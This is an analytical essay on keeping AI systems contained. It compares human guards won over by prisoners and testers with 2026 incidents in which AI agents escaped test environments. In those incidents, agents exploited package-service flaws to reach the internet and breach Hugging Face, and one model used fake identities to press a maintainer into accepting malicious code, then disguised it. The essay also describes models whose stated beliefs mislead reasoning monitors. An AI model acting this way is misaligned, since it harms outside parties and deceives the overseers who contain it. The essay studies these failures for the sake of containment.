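
The participants in these trials were mostly members of the public, with some students. They had no training in resisting persuasion and no rule to uphold. A trained guard would probably be harder to persuade, and some of the results support this. In Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Costello and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. An organisation could consider these traits when choosing guards.

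A guard can also change their opinion without breaching their duty. Suppose a conversation raises a guard's support for giving the AI internet access from 10 to 23 out of 100. The guard still opposes it, and may be unable to grant it alone. They could also lose their job or endanger other people by letting the AI out. But a guard may have authority to make small exceptions, and a modest change of opinion could be enough for them to make one.

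Researchers instructed the AI to persuade in all of these trials, so the results show how persuasive a model can be when told to, not how often it would try to influence a guard for its own reasons. The models were also far from superintelligent. Their advantage seems to come largely from producing more claims than a person can in the same time. A superintelligence might also find better arguments, and trials of present models cannot show how much more persuasive those would be.

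Finally, most of the trials report averages, but a box may fail because of one unusually persuadable guard. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the AI raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on average, but it moved 7% of people by 40 points or more. Those people were unsure at the start, so the figure is probably too high for guards who start out firmly opposed to opening the box. But if 7% of guards were that easy to persuade, a randomly chosen team of ten would have about a 52% chance of including at least one.

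## Cases of guards and checkers who were won over or made mistakes

Prison officers, network staff and safety testers have training, written rules and jobs they could lose, unlike most participants in persuasion trials. Some still fail, and investigators and reporters have reconstructed a few of these failures in detail.

### The Clinton prison escape

On the night of 5 June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. They climbed through holes they had cut in the backs of their cells, went through tunnels and a steam pipe, and came out of a manhole in the village outside. CNN's *3 years after an illicit relationship led to a riveting escape* calls it the first escape in the prison's 170-year history. A year later, the state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, attributed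 the escape to "chronic complacency and systemic failures" in a 150-page report, according to the television station WTSP.

Two staff members had helped. One was Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised the tailor shop where both men worked. The men began their plot in January 2015 and got her help almost at once. She had sexual encounters with Matt and sent secret love notes to Sweat, who later said he had written back only to "placate her". She brought in hacksaw blades and agreed to drive the getaway car, but stayed away on the night of the escape.

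Gene Palmer, a veteran officer, did smaller favours in return for Matt's paintings. According to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break, N.Y. inspector general's report blasts* (2016), he lent Matt pliers and a screwdriver to adjust an electrical outlet behind his cell. He also delivered frozen hamburger meat for Mitchell without knowing it contained the blades. NBC New York reported that Palmer insisted he knew nothing of the escape plan. This may well be true, since each favour would have looked harmless to someone unaware of the others.

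Mitchell and Palmer could not have got the men out if their colleagues had followed the prison's rules. WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) and Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High-profile Escape* describe how many of these rules had lapsed:

| Safeguard | What happened in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Bag searches at the front gate | Officers did not search Mitchell's bag |
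| Checks on inmates at night | Sweat left his cell on 85 nights, and more than 400 required checks failed to reveal it |
| Cell searches | A search of Matt's cell in March missed a hole measuring 18½ by 14½ inches |
| Tunnel inspections | Staff did not carry out the regular inspections |
| Supervision of staff | Managers left Mitchell in charge of the tailor shop, although she was known for getting too close to inmates |
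| Internal investigations | Officials were looking into Mitchell and Sweat by February, but did not interview relevant witnesses |

The night checks illustrate that even a large number of safeguards may provide little protection. If each of 400 checks had independently had only a 1% chance of being done properly, the officers would still have had a 98% chance of discovering that Sweat was missing. They missed him every time because they shared the same habits. One officer admitted that "we got lazy" and that he had falsified the records of his rounds, according to Newser's *Key to Inmates' Storied Escape* (2016). Matt and Sweat had noticed, and they chose a night when he was on duty.

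This case shows all four ways a guard can fail. Mitchell was a willing accomplice, Palmer carried the blades without knowing it, and the officers on night duty neglected their rounds. The fourth failure was a decision about cost. Mitchell's supervisor knew of her reputation but testified that "staff shortages and production pressures left her no option".

The prison's long record without an escape was also poor evidence that its checks worked, since it could equally mean that few inmates had seriously tested them. State officials had a warning in 2003, when two murderers escaped from another New York prison in circumstances that Leahy Scott considered similar.

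The problem continued despite publicity and prison sentences. Three months after the escape, Clinton hired another tailor-shop worker, who in 2017 had a five-month relationship with an inmate. She used a false name and a prepaid phone, and gave him $100 in cash. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports that this time an officer saw her acting strangely and investigators stepped in. The Inspector General's staff then made surprise visits to four prisons, where they found officers asleep on duty, unlocked basement doors and a hammock.

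### Air gaps that people carried malware across

The Stuxnet worm, which came to light in June 2010, probably did substantial damage to Iran's nuclear programme after somebody installed it at the Natanz nuclear facility. The control systems there were air-gapped, meaning they had no internet connection, so the attackers needed a person to carry the worm in. A Dutch engineer reportedly helped them as part of a covert operation. An air gap fails in such a case whether or not the person knows what he is carrying.

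In 2008, somebody plugged a flash drive into a laptop attached to the network of United States Central Command. The drive carried malicious code from a foreign intelligence agency, and nobody had to persuade the person who plugged it in to let the code through. The code spread undetected to both classified and unclassified systems, and the Pentagon needed nearly 14 months to remove it.

In both cases the attackers were outside and wanted to get something in, whereas a contained AI would want to get something out. This difference matters less because people who maintain an isolated machine carry files in both directions. The Pentagon responded by temporarily banning flash drives. Such a ban is a dumb barrier, which spares staff from judging each drive but slows their ordinary work.

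### What training buys

Organisations often respond to such incidents by training their staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large test of whether this works, with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Every month for eight months, the employees received a simulated phishing email, which imitated the messages attackers use to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Employees in one randomly chosen group saw only an error page if they clicked, while those in each of the other four groups saw a different kind of training page.

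On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, at about 12.1% instead of 13.8% across the study's ten emails. If an attacker sent one such email to a team of 20 people who decided independently, the chance that at least one would click would fall from 95% to 92%.

The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Switching from the first message to the second would raise an attacker's click rate by 29 percentage points, about 17 times as much as the training lowered it. Persistence also helped attackers, as the share of employees who had clicked on a link rose from about 10% after the first month to 56% after the eighth.

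The hospital system also required employees to take a general computer security course every year. Those who had just taken it were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before.

This is partly because few employees received much training. They saw a training page only after they had clicked on an email, more than half of the visits to these pages lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed the material in fewer than a quarter of visits. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, although they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which emails that only warned of consequences worked as well as training, so much of the benefit may come from the reminder.

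A handful of guards could get much better instruction than 20,000 hospital employees, and they would expect trouble, unlike a nurse reading email between patients. The trial is therefore a fair measure of training as large organisations usually deliver it, but it probably underestimates what training could achieve in a small project. Its results are still a reason not to count training as a layer of containment until someone has tested whether it changes what the guards do.

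### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case of a tester won over by the AI he was testing dates from 2022. Google had assigned Blake Lemoine, an engineer in its Responsible AI group, to find out whether its chatbot LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. In June, Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post that the conversations had turned to rights and personhood, and that Lemoine had come to believe LaMDA was a person. In one exchange, LaMDA's output described a fear of being turned off and compared shutdown to death.

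Lemoine first took his claims to his superiors, who looked into them and rejected them. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of a congressional committee and published an edited transcript. He also wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

There is no good evidence that LaMDA was trying to do any of this. It was a language model that produced plausible replies, and Lemoine's questions often invited the replies he received. Near the start of the published conversation, for example, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. A system can evidently win over a guard without planning to, so developers cannot rule out this failure by showing that their system has no goal of escaping.

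Unlike Mitchell, who knew she was doing wrong, Lemoine thought he was preventing a wrong. Rules and punishments are a weak deterrent for someone who believes that the contained system can suffer. Few experts agreed with Lemoine about LaMDA, but a future guard might have better reasons to believe the same of a different system. A sensible project would give that guard somewhere other than the press to take the concern.

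Google's other safeguards worked. Lemoine released transcripts but not the model, and his colleagues did not follow his example. The people with authority over LaMDA had not spent months talking to it as he had.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

LaMDA is primitive by today's standards, and attachment to AI models has spread beyond a few testers. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's model menu. Many users protested, some describing GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users again petitioned and posted under the slogan "keep4o", but this time OpenAI retired the model as planned.

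The first campaign therefore helped to keep the model available in ChatGPT for about six more months. This was a commercial decision about a product that OpenAI considered safe enough to sell, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do in an emergency. Many of the protesters also had practical reasons, such as preferring the way GPT-4o wrote. But the episode illustrates how customers can influence the executives who decide whether to withdraw a system. A system that many people had grown fond of would be harder to switch off, even if nobody inside the company cared about it.

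### Checking an answer by arguing with the system

A guard who doubts an answer will often ask the system to justify it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

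GPT-4 defended its recommendation more insistently the harder the consultants pushed. It usually responded first by adding statistics and other material to support its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, complimented the consultant and stressed its effort and openness, but kept its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

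The study has some weaknesses. Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that this kind of business case may not have a correct answer, in which case defending a position is reasonable. Reports of the study's size also differ. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, a larger figure that may include people who never tried to check the model's answers. The main finding concerns what GPT-4 wrote, not how often the consultants gave in.

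An adviser who is right should respond to a challenge with more evidence, but one who is wrong may do the same, so the guard can't judge the answer by the strength of its defence. In separate research, professionals who used AI on a managerial task chosen to be beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it.

The same caution applies to reviewers who ask a system to explain an alarm. Checking its first explanation against the logs would be safer than asking for a second one.

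### How often trained people fail

Case reports can show that a kind of failure happens and how. The Clinton report traces the blades from Mitchell's bag to the inmates' cells and names the checks that should have stopped them. It can't show what share of prison staff would have done what Mitchell did, because investigators wrote it only after an escape, and nobody publishes similar reports about staff who turn down an inmate's advances.

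Official statistics are of limited help. GAO's *Bureau of Prisons* (2025), an audit of the US federal prison system, reports 14,907 allegations of employee misconduct in the 2024 fiscal year, in a workforce of just over 35,000. That is about 43 allegations for every 100 employees, but several may concern the same person, and an allegation is not a finding of misconduct. The most common types were generally unprofessional conduct and failure to follow policy. The appearance of an inappropriate relationship with an inmate was also a frequent allegation, though not among the ten most common types.

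Even a reliable trend would be hard to interpret. Allegations rose sharply in 2024, and officials thought this was partly because the Bureau had encouraged staff and inmates to report misconduct. The count may rise because guards are behaving worse or because their colleagues are watching them more closely. GAO also found that posters in the prisons it visited told inmates how to report sexual misconduct but not other kinds, so some offences probably go uncounted.

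The phishing trial is the only evidence here that counts everyone who faced the same test, including those who passed. But it measures a single click, which is a much smaller lapse than smuggling in a blade.

### Where the comparison with prisons breaks down

Like any inmate, Matt worked at human speed. He had to win over Palmer in person, one painting at a time, and could not have won over every officer in the prison at once. An AI system can talk with all its guards at the same time if its developers run enough copies. It could also put much more work into each message, like the fast-thinking prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment.

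An escaped AI could also be harder to recapture than an escaped prisoner. More than 1,000 officers searched for Matt and Sweat, who were on foot and split up after a couple of weeks. An officer shot Matt dead after three weeks, and another captured Sweat two days later. If an AI system copied itself to other computers, there might be no single place to search, and recovering one copy would not recover the others.

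Prison officers and AI researchers also work in different conditions. An officer deals with many inmates, and so has some sense of what is normal and is less likely to spend most of the day on one of them. Colleagues are usually within sight. A researcher may spend months alone at a screen with one AI system and rely on it to finish the work. The tailor shop, where both of the relationships at Clinton began, was more like the researcher's situation than most of the prison was, because the same few people worked together every day and the supervisor needed the inmates' output.

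Some of the differences favour the people who guard an AI. They can record every word that passes between it and its guards, whereas nobody recorded what Matt said to Palmer. They can also reset the system, or try a suspicious request on a copy. The system has no physical presence, although Lemoine and the users of GPT-4o became attached through text and speech alone. Matt and Sweat certainly wanted to get out, whereas developers are often still trying to discover whether an AI system does.

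### Staffing rules that would have helped

Leahy Scott's 2016 recommendations included better screening of employees, careful night counts, more frequent inspections, and strict policies on contact between staff and inmates. After the second relationship, the state recommended more guards, cameras and better visibility in the tailor shops, and training for civilian staff in how inmates manipulate people. The phishing trial gives some reason to think the cameras and extra guards would help more than the training. Cameras and guards limit what one worker can do unseen, regardless of how that worker feels about an inmate.

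A two-person rule applies the same idea to decisions. Militaries use it for nuclear weapons, so that no one may be alone with a weapon or able to act on it without a second authorised person. For a contained AI, it could cover any change to the system's permissions and any file that leaves the box. Such a rule can decay when the second person stops checking. In the Clinton case, Mitchell already had to get past a second person, the officer at the front gate, who did not look in her bag.

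Rotation would limit how long any guard spends with the system. Banks often require staff in sensitive posts to take two weeks' leave in a row, partly because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface while they are away. But rotation also gives the system more people to try, so its value depends on how guards are won over:

| Assumption about the guards | One guard for a year | Four guards, three months each |
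|---|---|---|
| No risk for the first three months with the system, then a 5% chance of giving in each month | 37% | 0% |
| 7% of people would give in almost at once, and the rest never would | 7% | 25% |

The relationships at Clinton lasted for months, which fits the first row better. The persuasion trials, in which a few people changed their minds a great deal after one conversation, are closer to the second row. Developers could protect themselves against both by rotating the guards and requiring two of them to agree, so that an easily persuaded newcomer could not open the box alone.

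Limits on private contact are easier to impose in an AI project than in a prison. Developers could route every conversation through a shared channel, ban access from personal accounts, and have somebody who never talks to the system read a sample of the transcripts. This review would be useless if nobody checked that it took place, as with the night officers' rounds at Clinton. The officers who skipped those rounds also filled in the handwritten records, so the records could not prove that the rounds had happened. Software can log whether a reviewer opened a transcript and for how long, much as Ho and colleagues timed visits to the training pages.

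Walsh's article recommends checking the system's answers by verifying facts outside the chat, asking for neutral replies instead of confident ones, and using separate AI "judge agents" to criticise the output. Verifying facts outside the chat is the most dependable, since a judge built on a similar model might make the same mistakes.

Colleagues and bystanders are often the first to notice that a guard has been won over. An officer spotted the second Clinton relationship. DOJ OIG, the US Justice Department's inspector general, describes another case, in which an officer at a federal jail in Brooklyn had a months-long sexual relationship with an inmate. A second inmate later testified that he and another man had reported it in writing to the head of security. Such reports help only if somebody acts on them, and GAO found that about 37% of the federal prison system's 12,153 open misconduct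 cases had been unresolved for at least three years. An AI project could suspend a guard's access on the day of the report and investigate afterwards, as long as suspension carried no presumption of guilt, so that colleagues were willing to speak up.

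## AI models that reached outside their test environments in 2026

In prison cases and role-play games, a human takes the place of the AI. More direct evidence came in 2026, when AI models at several companies and one government institute reached real systems outside their test environments. Most of the tests measured hacking skill, so the testers had told the models to break into something and had switched off safeguards that would normally block such behaviour.

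### An escape that the testers asked for

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, reports that an early version of the model escaped its sandbox after a simulated user told it to try. The user also told it to send a message to the researcher running the test, which it did. It then published details of its escape without being asked. It did not gain access to its own weights, the parameters it would have needed to run on a computer outside Anthropic's control.

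The escape is good evidence of the model's technical skill but weak evidence about its guards, because they had told it to escape. The publication is more worrying, since details of one escape could help another system repeat it. Anthropic nevertheless considered the finished model its best aligned so far by essentially every available measure, but warned that its misaligned actions, though rare, could be very concerning because it was so capable.

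### Missed warnings at OpenAI

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

The agents worked on virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. They could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages, and they found previously unknown flaws in it that let them connect to the internet. They also left notes on the service, so agents that should have worked separately could share discoveries. They were looking for solutions to their test tasks, and eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports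 that they also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

The agents' skill opened this box, but OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to close it:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance.
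- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, OpenAI took it offline. Over two days, staff blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
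- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had just announced a break-in, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests.

The restart on 7 July closely resembles the earlier example of a team that disconnects a printer and assumes the problem is solved. OpenAI had fixed real flaws, but the agents still had the same tasks and reasons to look for a way out. The June alert may also have been easy to dismiss, because a hacking test produces suspicious activity even when it goes as planned.

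OpenAI had programs that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the most severe alerts, responders are now also expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, OpenAI kept the tests running because of doubts that would now lead it to pause them.

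### A connection that Anthropic did not know about

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents it found among 141,006 test runs. The models had been playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in breaking into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieving a hidden piece of data. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had left the connection open.

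Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in a fuller assessment in September. The models behaved quite differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and carried on in all four runs.
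- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it realised that its target was real. This may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic replayed the situation.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The runs that Anthropic examined in depth lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no human guard took part in them. The fourth case happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it only in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July had not noticed anything either. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity.

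Anthropic found no sign that the models had concealed evidence of their actions, coordinated with other agents, tried to evade oversight or pursued goals beyond their tasks. These findings are reassuring about motive, but the models still caused real break-ins without apparently trying to escape, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

The incident that led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests is the most relevant to persuasion. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

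The agents did not have to break out, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access, partly so they could download tools. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again.

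The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. A member of the public had also become suspicious and examined the code in a secure environment. Yudkowsky's game would not have allowed a gatekeeper this kind of help. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, about three days after it began, when a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

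The maintainer was guarding a software project rather than AISI's box, but also had to decide whether to let something through. The refusal is encouraging, but it is only one case, and even if such attempts succeeded 90% of the time, one in ten would still fail. AISI acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert.

Meta disclosed that a model had hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios. The Indian Express described a case at Google in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

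### What opened each box

The table compares the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI.

| Case | What the box was | What opened it | Who noticed, and how | How the guards failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | A sandboxed computer | The model's technical skill, on request | The researcher, from the model's message | They did not; the escape was the task |
| OpenAI | Virtual computers without internet access | The agents' technical skill | Staff, after a security alert on 19 July; they had not acted fully on earlier signs | Mistakes in handling warnings, and safeguards switched off for the test |
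| Anthropic's four cases | A simulated network, supposedly offline | A connection left open by mistake | Anthropic, by searching old records | A mistake, and safeguards switched off for the test |
| AISI | A simulated network and an isolated virtual machine, with internet access | AISI's decision to allow access | Staff, after an alert about unusual traffic | A limit loosened for the sake of the test, and a risk judgment that was out of date |

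These cases resulted mainly from mistakes and deliberate decisions to loosen a limit, along with technical skill in two of them. No model persuaded one of its own guards to let it out.

The testers had sensible reasons for loosening limits, because they could not measure how well a model hacks if it refused or a filter stopped it. But OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. AISI says that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The same rule became less safe with each new model, so protection weakened without anyone having to relax the rule.

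Staff also gave some of the models a reason to look outside by setting tasks that were very hard or impossible. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. At AISI, errors in some instructions made the intended solution impossible. Task difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents took unauthorised actions even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

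### When the investigators believed the model

In its first report, in July, Anthropic largely accepted Mythos 5's own account of what it was doing. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that the model had believed this and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September. It now thought the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task, and it regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

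Anthropic changed its mind partly because of an experiment in which it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but was about as likely to continue. An unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

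Asking the model what it was doing was also unreliable. Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might have real effects. It acknowledged that they might in 13% of its answers. This rose to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the model's operators would not read. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the model's answers depended partly on who it expected to read them.

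Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, studied the same problem using simulated versions of the AISI incident. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test to the summary Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work. The model increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm somebody and was not allowed, but it attacked in every sample when they let it continue the task. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

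Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. Still, a guard who interviewed one of these models before giving it a task could have received a correct and reassuring answer that did not predict what the model would do.

A model's reasoning can also mislead an automated guard. Anthropic tested whether new monitoring programs that review a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the company's incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated and therefore harmless. Other monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

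This is the closest any of the models came to persuading one of its own guards, although the guard was a program and the test took place afterwards. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. A system may convince a guard without intending to, as with LaMDA and Lemoine.

One of the agents at OpenAI stopped because it recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused to take part. A project that uses AI agents to guard other agents would need to make sure that the guards could not mistake a message from a guarded agent for an order from the developers.

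### Whether newer models stay inside

Later Claude models have done much better in tests. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), gives results from a sandbox that the testers had deliberately weakened. They measured how often each model used credentials or files from outside it:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
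| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but 3.1% is still high for a system that does many tasks. If each task independently carried that chance, a model would have about a 96% probability of doing this at least once in 100 such tasks. A properly built sandbox would offer fewer openings, so the rate in normal use should be lower.

It is less clear why the newer models behave better. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training had reduced biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues think Opus 5.5 may have done well in their replays partly because it was more aware that it might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5.2 also voices suspicion that it is being tested more often than other recent Claude models do. The explanation matters for containment because better training should also help outside tests, but caution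 that depends on suspecting a test might disappear when the model thinks nobody is checking.

### Why successful persuasion might not appear in the reports

The models may have persuaded no guards simply because they had little opportunity or need to. They worked for hours without talking to anyone, and Anthropic's models already had an open connection. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how well guards would resist a system that talked to them every day. Mythos 5 turned to the software maintainer only after failing to solve AISI's challenge by permitted means. If developers close the technical routes, models that keep trying to finish a task may try to persuade people more often.

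Incident reports are also much more likely to reveal break-ins than persuasion. An agent that breaks into a server leaves unusual network traffic, unexpected accounts or an angry victim. A guard persuaded by an AI uses their own password to make a change they are authorized to make, so the log would show an ordinary approval. The guard might remember the change as their own idea.

The searches in 2026 were not designed to find such changes. Anthropic's widest search began by looking through its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This could reveal a connection that should not have existed, but not whether a conversation with a model had led someone to approve it. That conversation might have happened weeks earlier, in a different project, or with a person who then persuaded the colleague who approved the connection.

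If each case in which a system persuaded a guard to loosen a limit had only a 10% chance of being discovered, there would be a 59% chance that five such cases had all gone undiscovered. The 10% is only an illustration, but even break-ins with extensive records went unnoticed for months.

There is no evidence that a model influenced AISI's decision to allow internet access or OpenAI's decision to resume its tests, and both have ordinary explanations. But as staff increasingly use AI models to plan and review their work, it will be harder to tell whether a model influenced such a decision. Investigators looking for persuasion would start with the decisions instead of the network traffic. They would list every limit that somebody had loosened, then check whether that person, or anyone who advised them, had first discussed it with the system.
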